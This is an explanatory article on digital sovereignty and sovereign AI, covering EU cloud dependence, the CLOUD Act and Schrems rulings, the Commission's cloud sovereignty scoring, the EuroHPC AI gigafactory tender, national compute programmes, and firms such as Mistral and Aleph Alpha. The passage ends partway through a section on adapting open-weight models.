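# Digital sovereignty and national AI

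## What digital sovereignty means and how it came to cover AI

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of a bloc such as the European Union, to control the data, digital infrastructure and digital services it depends on. Governments invoke it when they ask where a hospital's records are stored, who can read them, and who could switch off the machines that hold them. Since about 2023, they have applied the idea to artificial intelligence by funding national computing centres and AI models and writing purchasing rules that favour domestic suppliers.

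The dependence that worries European governments is easiest to see in cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power over the internet. EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not changed since, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Three American companies hold over 70 percent. The Commission also repeats a broader estimate that the EU relies on outsiders for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That figure combines very different things, so it is a better guide to overall dependence than to the risk in any particular area.

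### The terms, and the question they leave open

Officials often use several related terms interchangeably. *Strategic autonomy* comes from European defence policy and means the capacity to act without depending on others. When the EU applied the term to trade policy, it added "open" to signal that trade and partnerships would continue. *Technological sovereignty* covers all critical technologies, including solar panels, batteries and chips, and governments pursue it largely through industrial policy. Burwell and Propp (2026), in the Atlantic Council report *Digital sovereignty*, treat digital sovereignty as a related but narrower concept, concerned mainly with the online world and, until recently, more with rules than with hardware.

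They add that nobody has defined the term clearly. WIK's *Digital sovereignty* reviewed official positions in the EU, its 27 member states and the United Kingdom and also found no uniform concept, only three recurring concerns: privacy, cybersecurity and strategic control. *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research centre, gives a working definition of digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity to exercise strategic independence in the digital domain. The brief extends that capacity to regulation, infrastructure, markets and citizens' digital skills, a scope so broad that it is hard to think of a digital policy it would exclude.

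Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, explain the term's vagueness by treating it as a way of arguing, not as a legal concept. People who use it are usually demanding something for the state, domestic companies, or individual users, and these demands can conflict. For example, a law that keeps data inside the country may protect citizens from foreign spies but make their data easier for their own police to reach. The term may now gain a legal meaning for cloud services. The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a law the Commission proposed in June 2026, sets out graded levels that Digital Watch's *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* presents as the first legal definition of a sovereign cloud.

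*Sovereign AI* is the youngest of the terms. It means government-backed computing power, models or data intended to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. AI needs a "stack" of layers (chips, data centres, cloud services, data, models, applications), and a country may control some of them and import the rest. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, therefore treat it as a matter of degree and put the choice into a formula. A government divides a fixed budget among data (D), computing power (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning the embedding of local languages and values. Each capacity runs from 0 to 1 with diminishing returns, and a weighted sum of the four gives a sovereignty score S. Control over models gets a bonus proportional to D × C, so a country with abundant data and no computing power gains nothing from that term. The government also chooses a degree of openness O,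 from 0 for self-sufficiency to 1 for full international participation, and maximises

W = αS + (1 − α) · g · ln(1 + kO) − λpO

α is the weight it puts on sovereignty. The logarithm represents the gains from foreign research, talent and markets, g and k set the size of those gains, and λp is the penalty it assigns to each added unit of exposure. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of openness, O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, when that value is between 0 and 1. This level falls as foreign ties look riskier.

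The result is sensible but less conclusive than it seems, because governments choose the weights themselves. More seriously, S depends only on what a country spends, so it doesn't distinguish a data centre full of imported chips from one full of domestic chips, a distinction European governments argue about.

Digital sovereignty can mean requiring European suppliers or managing the risks from foreign ones. An ownership test excludes companies under foreign control, while a risk test admits any supplier with adequate safeguards for the service it provides. The Commission's 2026 communication supports elements of both approaches. It states that technological sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", but on the same page sets the goal of "progressing towards a full European technology stack".

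Member states divide along similar lines. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The path to digital autonomy* describes France as the only member state that consistently backs its own champions, such as the cloud company OVHcloud and the AI developer Mistral. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni oppose a complete break with American technology, partly because they fear losing US support for Ukraine and NATO. Germany and others have also suggested "Made with Europe", meaning closer partnership with countries like Canada, the UK and Norway. Latvia's economy minister argues against buying European, saying that most European companies do not operate at the level of their American counterparts.

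### From Chinese doctrine to a quarrel over data

China used the word first, and for a different purpose. In June 2010 its government issued a white paper, published in English by Xinhua (2010), declaring that the internet within Chinese territory is under Chinese sovereignty and demanding respect for that sovereignty. China Media Project's *Internet sovereignty* (2015) interprets the principle as reserving to Beijing the right to control information within the country and across its borders, even where this affects the rights of people elsewhere. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, based the claim on international law, arguing that the UN Charter makes states equal and so each may choose its own model of internet regulation without interference. Rights groups replied, in DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015), that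 Beijing was only trying to justify its own enforcement of authority online. Russia later adapted the doctrine.

The Chinese leadership has since also become concerned with supply. At a Politburo session in April 2025, the first on AI since 2018, Xi called for mastery of high-end chips and foundational software and for an "autonomously controllable" AI system, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). American export controls, which limit what foreign countries may buy, only partly explain this. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expected the country's plan for 2026–2030 to direct massive support to the chip industry even with powerful US-designed chips available. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese firms were set to dominate the country's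 AI servers as the American chip designer Nvidia retreated. When Washington tightened its controls again in November 2026, Chinese chipmakers turned further towards domestic suppliers, though industry insiders told Yicai Global for *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* that much depends on whether those suppliers have the capacity.

Europe became interested in digital sovereignty through concerns about privacy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the agency intercepted communications, including those of Europeans. Pohle and Thiel find the reaction slightly paradoxical, because governments asked for national control over data and networks rather than objecting to the concentration of surveillance power itself. Deutsche Telekom, for instance, proposed routing traffic within Europe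 so that it never passed through exchange points elsewhere. The plan failed because it lacked political support, and critics warned that such schemes would break the internet into national segments.

Two legal conflicts with the United States kept attention on the issue, one of them over criminal investigations. In 2013 American prosecutors sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to a server abroad, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case in 2018, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored.

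Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's order is not by itself sufficient reason to transfer personal data. The order must ordinarily be based on an international agreement, unless the regulation allows the transfer on other grounds. A provider that receives an American order for a French customer's files may therefore have to violate either American law or the GDPR.

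The CLOUD Act allows the United States to sign agreements with other governments that let each side's investigators request evidence directly from the other's companies. The UK and Australia have signed such agreements, and British agencies have made more than 20,000 requests. The EU authorised talks in 2019, but Burwell and Propp report that the Trump administration has since paused them without explanation. They also note that Belgium and several other EU countries claim similar powers over data abroad, which makes the American law less unusual than its reputation in Brussels suggests.

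The choice between an ownership test and a risk test depends partly on how far the act reaches. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes it as covering companies with headquarters in the United States. Burwell and Propp describe it more broadly, as covering providers with a presence there. On their reading, the act still reaches an American provider that stores its data in Frankfurt, and a European provider with an American business cannot assume that its nationality protects it.

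The other conflict concerns intelligence agencies. EU law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if its protection there is essentially equivalent to Europe's. After Snowden's disclosures, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook's transfers to the United States could not meet that standard. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement thousands of companies relied on for such transfers. The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, the Privacy Shield, which Schrems also challenged.

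In Schrems II, decided in July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield. It found that US surveillance law let agencies collect more data than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to contest this before an independent tribunal. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but only after checking whether the receiving country's law would prevent them from honoring the contract's protections. Meta told US securities regulators that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe.

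A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, added safeguards and a new channel for complaints. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by the French parliamentarian Philippe Latombe, who has appealed. Schrems doubts it will last, because the Trump administration has acted against the independence of American oversight bodies.

In 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and Europeans, already worried about foreign access to their data, began to ask whether Washington might also order cloud companies to stop serving them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised to contest any such order in court. The danger became concrete for AI in June 2026, when US models were suspended. Privacy rules do not protect against a loss of service. A customer can encrypt its files so that a foreign government cannot read them, but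 it still cannot run its payroll on a service that has been cut off.

### European plans and the test of Gaia-X

The EU had begun making plans to address these anxieties before the Schrems II judgment of July 2020. In February, the Commission published a white paper on AI and a data strategy that aimed to create a single European market for data. Its new industrial strategy, published in March, tied the digital transition to strategic autonomy. In July, Germany took over the presidency of the Council of the EU and announced that it would make digital sovereignty a guiding theme of European digital policy.

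The EU set numerical targets in its Digital Decade programme, adopted in 2022. By 2030, at least three quarters of EU companies are to use cloud services, big data or AI, and Europe is to make at least 20 percent of the world's cutting-edge semiconductors by value. A company that rents an American AI model counts towards the first target, even though it deepens the EU's dependence on foreign technology. The Commission put the EU's share of world semiconductor production at around 10 percent in 2026.

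Gaia-X was an early test of whether Europeans could build an alternative. The French and German economy ministers presented it in June 2020 with 22 founding members, half from each country, including SAP, Siemens, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and OVHcloud. Its founders wanted a federation of providers rather than one giant European cloud company. The providers would follow common technical rules so that customers could combine their services, move data between them and know which law applied. In theory, the group would then offer the same range of services as a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) without any member having to become one.

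The association then admitted the hyperscalers themselves, along with China's Alibaba and Huawei. There was a case for letting them in, since standards are of little use to customers if the largest providers ignore them. But the French cloud company Scaleway left in 2021, complaining of their influence. Burwell and Propp judge that Gaia-X has mainly produced standards, specifications and labels and has not changed the commercial landscape, and the market shares support their assessment. Common rules could make it easier to leave an American provider, but they did not give customers a cheaper or better alternative.

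### The turn to AI

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, concluded in his September 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, that it was too late for the EU to develop systematic challengers to the big American cloud companies. He still wanted a domestic industry able to supply sovereign cloud services where security required them. According to the report, American developers had made around 70 percent of the world's foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build applications) since 2017. Venture capitalists invested an estimated $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China.

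Draghi attributed the gap to Europe's failure to profit from the first wave of the internet, which left it without large technology companies, and he counted heavy regulation among the reasons that new ones fail to grow. If he is right, these problems cause Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, and a government that banned those suppliers without fixing the shortage of capital and scale would have fewer services because European companies would not replace them.

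Supporters of EuroStack want to address the shortage directly. The best-known version of the proposal is a February 2025 study by Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They divide digital technology into seven layers: raw materials, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud infrastructure, software, and data and AI. They argue that Europe should have capacity in each, at a cost of about €300 billion over ten years. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has taken up the idea and wants public bodies to buy European technology, which would give new suppliers their first customers.

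The main objection to EuroStack is its cost. Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, has put it at more than €5 trillion, compared with the €300 billion proposed for EuroStack. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but the two figures also seem to cover different things. The smaller appears to cover a programme of investment, and the larger the replacement of all the technology Europe now imports. Since €300 billion can't be expected to buy independence in all seven of EuroStack's layers, its backers must choose between a foothold in each and greater progress in fewer.

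Outside Europe, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did much to popularise the phrase "sovereign AI". He told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a nation's data holds its language, history and culture, and that it should not let others refine that data and sell it back. He has made this case to many governments. Chatham House lists the results in Asia: an agreement with Vietnam on a research centre, partnerships in Japan, and a part in Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, which serve local languages.

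Nvidia sells these governments the specialised chips, known as GPUs, that train and run AI models, along with the networking equipment, complete servers and software to build a national data centre. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors to expect more than $20 billion of sovereign AI revenue that financial year, over twice the previous year's. Its chips power 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make Huang's argument false, and Indonesia does have reasons to want models that handle its languages well. But in his version of sovereignty, a country that owns its data, models and data centres still buys its chips from Nvidia.

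The CNAS index is the best available measure of how widely the idea has spread. It includes a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and puts material public investment into domestic computing power, models or data. The index records one such project in January 2023 and 185 by the end of June 2026, across 67 countries and the EU. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) puts the total at 184. Infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Forty percent of the countries have a single project.

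The definition is based on who funds a project and why, regardless of who controls it. One entry is the $3.54 billion Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which the American company Oracle operates on Nvidia chips. Another is a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town with an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million. Each counts as one project, so the total reflects how many governments have taken up the idea but gives little indication of how much any of them has built.

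Disclosed spending, by contrast, is concentrated in a few countries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders for roughly 90 percent. Outside that group, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. These figures are hard to compare because CNAS adds together announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, and often cannot tell them apart from its sources. A country can therefore rank high because it has announced large plans, even if it is slow to carry them out.

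## How governments secure cloud services and computing power

A government that wants more control over its digital services can change what it buys or pay for something new. The EU is doing both. It has begun to grade cloud suppliers by how much control foreigners have over them, and it wants private consortia to build very large AI data centres in Europe.

### Grading cloud suppliers

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives and gives a supplier an assurance level from 0 to 4 on each. At level 0, a foreign company has exclusive control under foreign law. At level 1, it still has exclusive control, and EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, EU law is enforceable, but foreign companies keep indirect control. At level 3, their control is marginal, and at level 4 there are no critical foreign dependencies.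 The Commission first used these levels in a tender for cloud services for the EU institutions.

Evaluators also calculate a score. They divide the supplier's points on each objective by the maximum available, multiply the result by the objective's weight, and add up the eight products:

Sovereignty score = Σ (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The example below uses an invented European company that runs a cloud from German data centres with its own staff, licensed American software, and Nvidia chips. The weights are the Commission's, but the results are made up.

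| Objective | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, finance) | 15% | 80% | 12 | 3 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 70% | 7 | 2 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Operational | 15% | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 30% | 6 | 2 |
| Technology | 15% | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9 | 3 |
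| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **60%** | **2 (the lowest)** |

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets a supplier's overall level at its lowest level on any objective. The first tender required at least level 2, so this company would have qualified, and its 60 percent would have counted in the comparison with other qualifying bids. If its critical subcontractors had refused all audits and its supply-chain level had dropped to 1, the Commission would have had to reject it, however well it scored on everything else.

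Supply chains carry the most weight and are the area European suppliers can do least to improve. The Commission concedes in the guidance that level 4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It suggests temporarily relaxing the level so that buyers can better distinguish between providers, especially by their exposure to hostile takeovers. That would make the scale more useful, but a service running on imported chips could then be labelled "full digital sovereignty". The Commission also found that checking suppliers' own declarations took a lot of work. Bidders had to answer 43 questions, 19 of them separately for every technical layer of the service.

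Under the guidance, a service built on American technology can qualify for level 2 if its operator is legally separate and could keep it running without access to that technology. The guidance accepts this even though updates and security patches would stop, leaving the service less secure as new flaws emerged. A cloud under an American parent's exclusive control stays at level 1. Level 3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law, which is hard to reconcile with the CLOUD Act. If Burwell and Propp are right about how far that act reaches, some European providers with American operations could also fail to meet level 3.

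CADA would extend this approach to public buyers across the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, member states would carry out sovereignty risk assessments, and a common procurement framework would help public bodies compare offers and use their joint buying power. Data centres in designated "acceleration zones" would get permits faster. The aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to meet the EU's full needs by 2035.

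CADA is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say on the bill and can still change how it treats foreign ownership. Because the bill uses graded levels, it is unlikely to set a single rule for all American-owned clouds. They could presumably still compete where a risk assessment calls for a low level, but would struggle where it calls for a high one.

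More data centres would not by themselves reduce foreign dependence. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment for CADA describes how operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with them bring a faster return. Quicker permits could therefore lead to more data centres in Europe whose capacity is leased to the same three companies.

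### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU builds computing power mainly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU and participating states use to fund and run supercomputers. Its AI factories are centres built around these machines, where start-ups, smaller companies and researchers get computing time and technical help. The most powerful of the supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has the capacity of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which EuroHPC uses as its unit of measurement.

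In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an investment programme that included money for much larger sites called AI gigafactories. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In January 2026 the EU created a legal basis for supporting the gigafactories with Regulation 2026/150, which lets public authorities either pay part of the cost of the computing infrastructure or commit to buying computing time of equivalent value.

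On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories. Each winning consortium must finance, build and run its own site. Once the site is running, the EU and participating states pay a pre-agreed price for a guaranteed share of its computing time, in instalments over a period such as five years. This guaranteed income should make it easier for the consortium to raise money, but it also moves some of the commercial risk to the public, because the agreed price may look high if computing gets cheaper.

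Reports of the tender give different minimum sizes, partly because some mention only the final one. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), for instance, gives 75,000 and 100,000 chips. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set a lower minimum for each site's first phase:

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
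| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

A consortium can meet these minimums with fewer chips if each is more powerful than an H100. A medium site does not need to be bigger than JUPITER in its first phase. Seven sites at their minimum sizes would together have the computing power of 220,000 H100s in the first phase and 600,000 in the second.

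EU payments also may not exceed 17 percent of what a consortium spends on computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match them. If the infrastructure costs €3 billion, a large site could receive up to €510 million, while a medium one could receive only €500 million, its ceiling. With equal national contributions, public buyers would cover about a third of the infrastructure's cost. Many bidders would spend too little to receive the top payment of €1 billion, which would require a large site to have about €5.9 billion of computing infrastructure. EuroHPC's indicative cost for a whole gigafactory is at least €4–5 billion.

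Most of the EU's own contribution is still uncertain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget to the first phase, with €400 million for the medium sites and €600 million for the large ones. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028. The widely quoted €30 billion is a target that also counts €5 billion in matching national money and the €20 billion or more that the Commission hopes to attract from private investors.

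### Bids, and who may use the sites

Bidders for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to commit. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission moved the tender deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December after receiving no offers. In early November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. It also told anyone who had already bid to resubmit, for technical reasons. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported a further extension for large sites, to 30 December. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

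Several groups have announced plans. Spain's government and the Catalan regional government have joined Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing to compete for a large site. Lockwood, a researcher who tracks the bids, lists it as a joint proposal with Portugal for Móra la Nova in Catalonia, starting at 54 megawatts with an option to expand to 179. Lockwood also describes AION, a French consortium led by the cloud company Scaleway. AION is aiming for 200 megawatts and computing power equivalent to 288,000 Nvidia H100 chips, almost three times the minimum for a large site.

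A Nordic-Baltic group formed more recently. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as one gigafactory, though they have yet to choose the Swedish location. EuroHPC permits this only if one of the sites reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents, so bidders cannot qualify by linking several small data centres.

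The tender combines an ownership test with a risk test. Each consortium needs a coordinator under the effective control of EU member states, their entities or their citizens. To assess control, EuroHPC examines vetoes, board appointments and financial ties as well as shareholdings. Qualified staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and operational data must stay there. Foreign subcontractors may take part if the bidder shows that they do not compromise EU jurisdiction or control.

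The conditions are much weaker for chips than for software. EuroHPC expects each site to have a European-controlled software stack working within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to consider European chips in the second phase. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia obtain hardware. It presents these letters as part of the EU's trade agreement with the United States.

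The most disputed provision concerns anchor customers, the large buyers whose long contracts make a site commercially viable. EuroHPC lets hyperscalers be anchor customers and keep operational control of the capacity they rent. The services they sell using that capacity may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to support such large sites are likely to be the ones whose dominance the programme should reduce. It also questions whether European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale.

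EuroHPC's reason is that large cloud companies can help a gigafactory start operating and cover its costs, especially in the first phase. Operators might want them as customers because public money covers only about a third of the spending on computing infrastructure, and none of the cost of buildings or electricity. As safeguards, the screening of end users covers the hyperscalers' part of the site, and a consortium that relies on a few big customers must present a time-bound plan to bring in more of the European AI sector. But that plan can only succeed if European demand grows. If it doesn't, the operator will have a strong reason to renew the hyperscaler's contract, and Europe will have helped to pay for a data centre that mainly serves an American cloud company.

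### Other routes to computing power

Governments elsewhere have made different choices about who owns and runs their infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates has been the most willing to let foreign companies operate it. Oracle runs the Abu Dhabi cloud, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building. The project depends on American permission to import the chips. Saudi Arabia also depends on this permission but has put a national company in charge. Humain, founded in May 2025 and owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres, buys chips from Nvidia and AMD, and develops Arabic-language models.

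Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies. In April 2024 its economy ministry promised five of them up to ¥72.5 billion for AI computing, including about ¥50 billion for Sakura Internet. The companies own and run the equipment, which keeps operations under Japanese control, but much of the money goes to Nvidia for chips.

India has focused on lowering the price users pay for computing power. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, private data-centre companies offer their GPUs to start-ups, researchers and public bodies, and the state pays up to 40 percent of the bill. By late 2025 the scheme had more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. The scheme can expand quickly because the government does not have to build data centres first. EuroHPC also buys time on privately owned machines, but it uses the purchase to get new sites built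 and sets conditions on who controls them.

Britain has focused more on publicly funded research machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government plans to expand public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Canada's C$2 billion programme includes up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to attract investment in commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing.

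### Chips, scale and cost

All these programmes have to buy advanced chips, often from Nvidia. The EU tried to strengthen its chip industry with the Chips Act of 2023, which aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment towards the 20 percent production target for 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to meet the target, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent. Three months later Intel cancelled the €30 billion factory it had planned in Magdeburg, Germany.

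Even a higher share would not necessarily supply a gigafactory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for example, is building a plant in Dresden with German state aid, but it will make chips for cars and industrial equipment on older processes than AI chips require. In 2026 the Commission proposed a revision, the Chips Act 2.0, alongside CADA. The revised act would promote investment in advanced semiconductors and try to create demand by connecting chip companies with the industries that buy from them. Demand matters because a European AI chip needs customers before anyone will pay to manufacture it in volume. The gigafactories could be customers, but EuroHPC does not require them to use European chips, so they do not yet guarantee any orders.

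Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that rate, they would spend €30 billion, the total hoped for across all the gigafactories, in under three weeks. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' budgets are worldwide and include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the gap is too large for the gigafactories to replace the hyperscalers.

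Estimates of the cost of digital sovereignty depend heavily on how many layers of the stack a government is supposed to replace and how many years of running costs are included. Critics conclude that sovereignty is unaffordable, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with large technology companies among its funders, has put the cost at $4.2 trillion, or nearly six years of capital spending by the four American companies at their 2026 rate. That figure is a useful warning to politicians who promise a complete European stack, but it is much less relevant to a government that wants a secure cloud for its tax records or guaranteed computing time for its universities.

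Supporters of a narrower policy reply that partial control costs far less. Seven gigafactories would cost €28 billion to €35 billion at EuroHPC's indicative price, and a ministry can require level 2 or 3 for its most sensitive services while buying the rest on the open market. Europe would still depend on imported chips, but losing that supply would do damage more slowly than losing a foreign-run cloud service, which a supplier can switch off at once. If chip deliveries stopped, a European operator could generally keep using the chips it had already installed, and the damage would build up over several years as they aged and it could not replace them.

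## How countries build their own AI models

A publicly funded data centre does little for a country's independence if everyone who rents it runs an American model. Governments have therefore begun to pay for models too. Some back a national company. Others adapt a foreign open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. A growing number train a model from scratch in a public programme. All three approaches generally need imported chips, but they differ in who owns the resulting model and who decides when to release a better version.

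### Backing a national company

French AI policy began with a worry about losing researchers. In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani warned in a government-commissioned report that France and Europe were becoming digital colonies of foreign companies. He proposed opening up public data, concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, and paying public researchers more so that fewer would leave. President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion by 2022. France set up research institutes in four cities and built a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, on which an international group of researchers trained the open model BLOOM in 2022.

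Mistral owes as much to American companies as to this strategy. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix at Meta, before they founded the company in Paris in April 2023. After Mistral was founded, the state's investment bank, Bpifrance, became a shareholder, and Macron urged television viewers to download the company's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026), he made the company a standard-bearer for French innovation. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that he also called for a European preference in public procurement in November 2025.

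Mistral's most capable model is Large 4, which it previewed on 6 October 2026 and released for download on 29 October. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

Mistral's Large 4 scores 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, by the company's own figures. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that this ties with GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, while Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9 percent. The preview of Large 4 scored 28 percent, and Mistral credits the improvement to three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that the preview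 cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

Arthur Mensch predicted in October that Mistral would catch up with the American AI giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Mistral's Large 4 model supports the more modest claim that a European company can match the best Chinese open models at some tasks.

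Mensch put Mistral's revenue at an annual rate of over $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). In April, the company forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). It also has a target of €1 billion for 2026, which VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* describes as revenue for the year. Steady growth from February's rate to $80 million in December would bring in only about $650 million over the year, so the €1 billion target requires either much faster growth or a looser definition of annual revenue.

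Much of Mistral's capital is foreign. South Korea's Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September 2026, which valued the company at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists investors including the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Nvidia and funds managed by BlackRock, alongside ASML, Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Foreign minority shareholders do not necessarily control a company, but Nvidia's stake is more sensitive because it also supplies the chips Mistral needs for its next model.

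Germany's equivalent, Aleph Alpha, was founded in Heidelberg in 2019. It built a family of large language models called Luminous and sold itself as a sovereign supplier to government and industry. In September 2024 it switched from training large general models to making software that helps organisations use AI. The European Open Source AI Index quotes its founder, Jonas Andrulis, as saying that having a European language model was not enough of a business: "It doesn't justify the investment." The company's revenue in 2023 was under €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), far too little to pay for frontier models, the most capable of their time.

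Aleph Alpha still makes small models. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported the release of one called Kolibri, for public administration and industry, in October. But the company may soon no longer be solely German. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere, in a deal that reportedly values the combined company at $20 billion. If regulators approve, the combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026). The German retailer Schwarz Group plans to provide €500 million in financing.

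A Canadian partner may be acceptable to Germans who prefer "Made with Europe" to strict European ownership. But the merger shows that relying on a national company is risky, because its owners can sell it. Open weights offer some protection. A government that has downloaded Large 4 could keep running it if Mistral were sold, but it would have no right to the next model.

### Adapting a foreign model

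Adapting an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch, because the original developer has already paid for the most expensive part. From trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the base model has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A national team continues this training on text in the country's languages, usually mixing in some English so that the model retains what it learned earlier. The team then fine-tunes the model on example questions and answers, and often on pairs of answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions in the local language.

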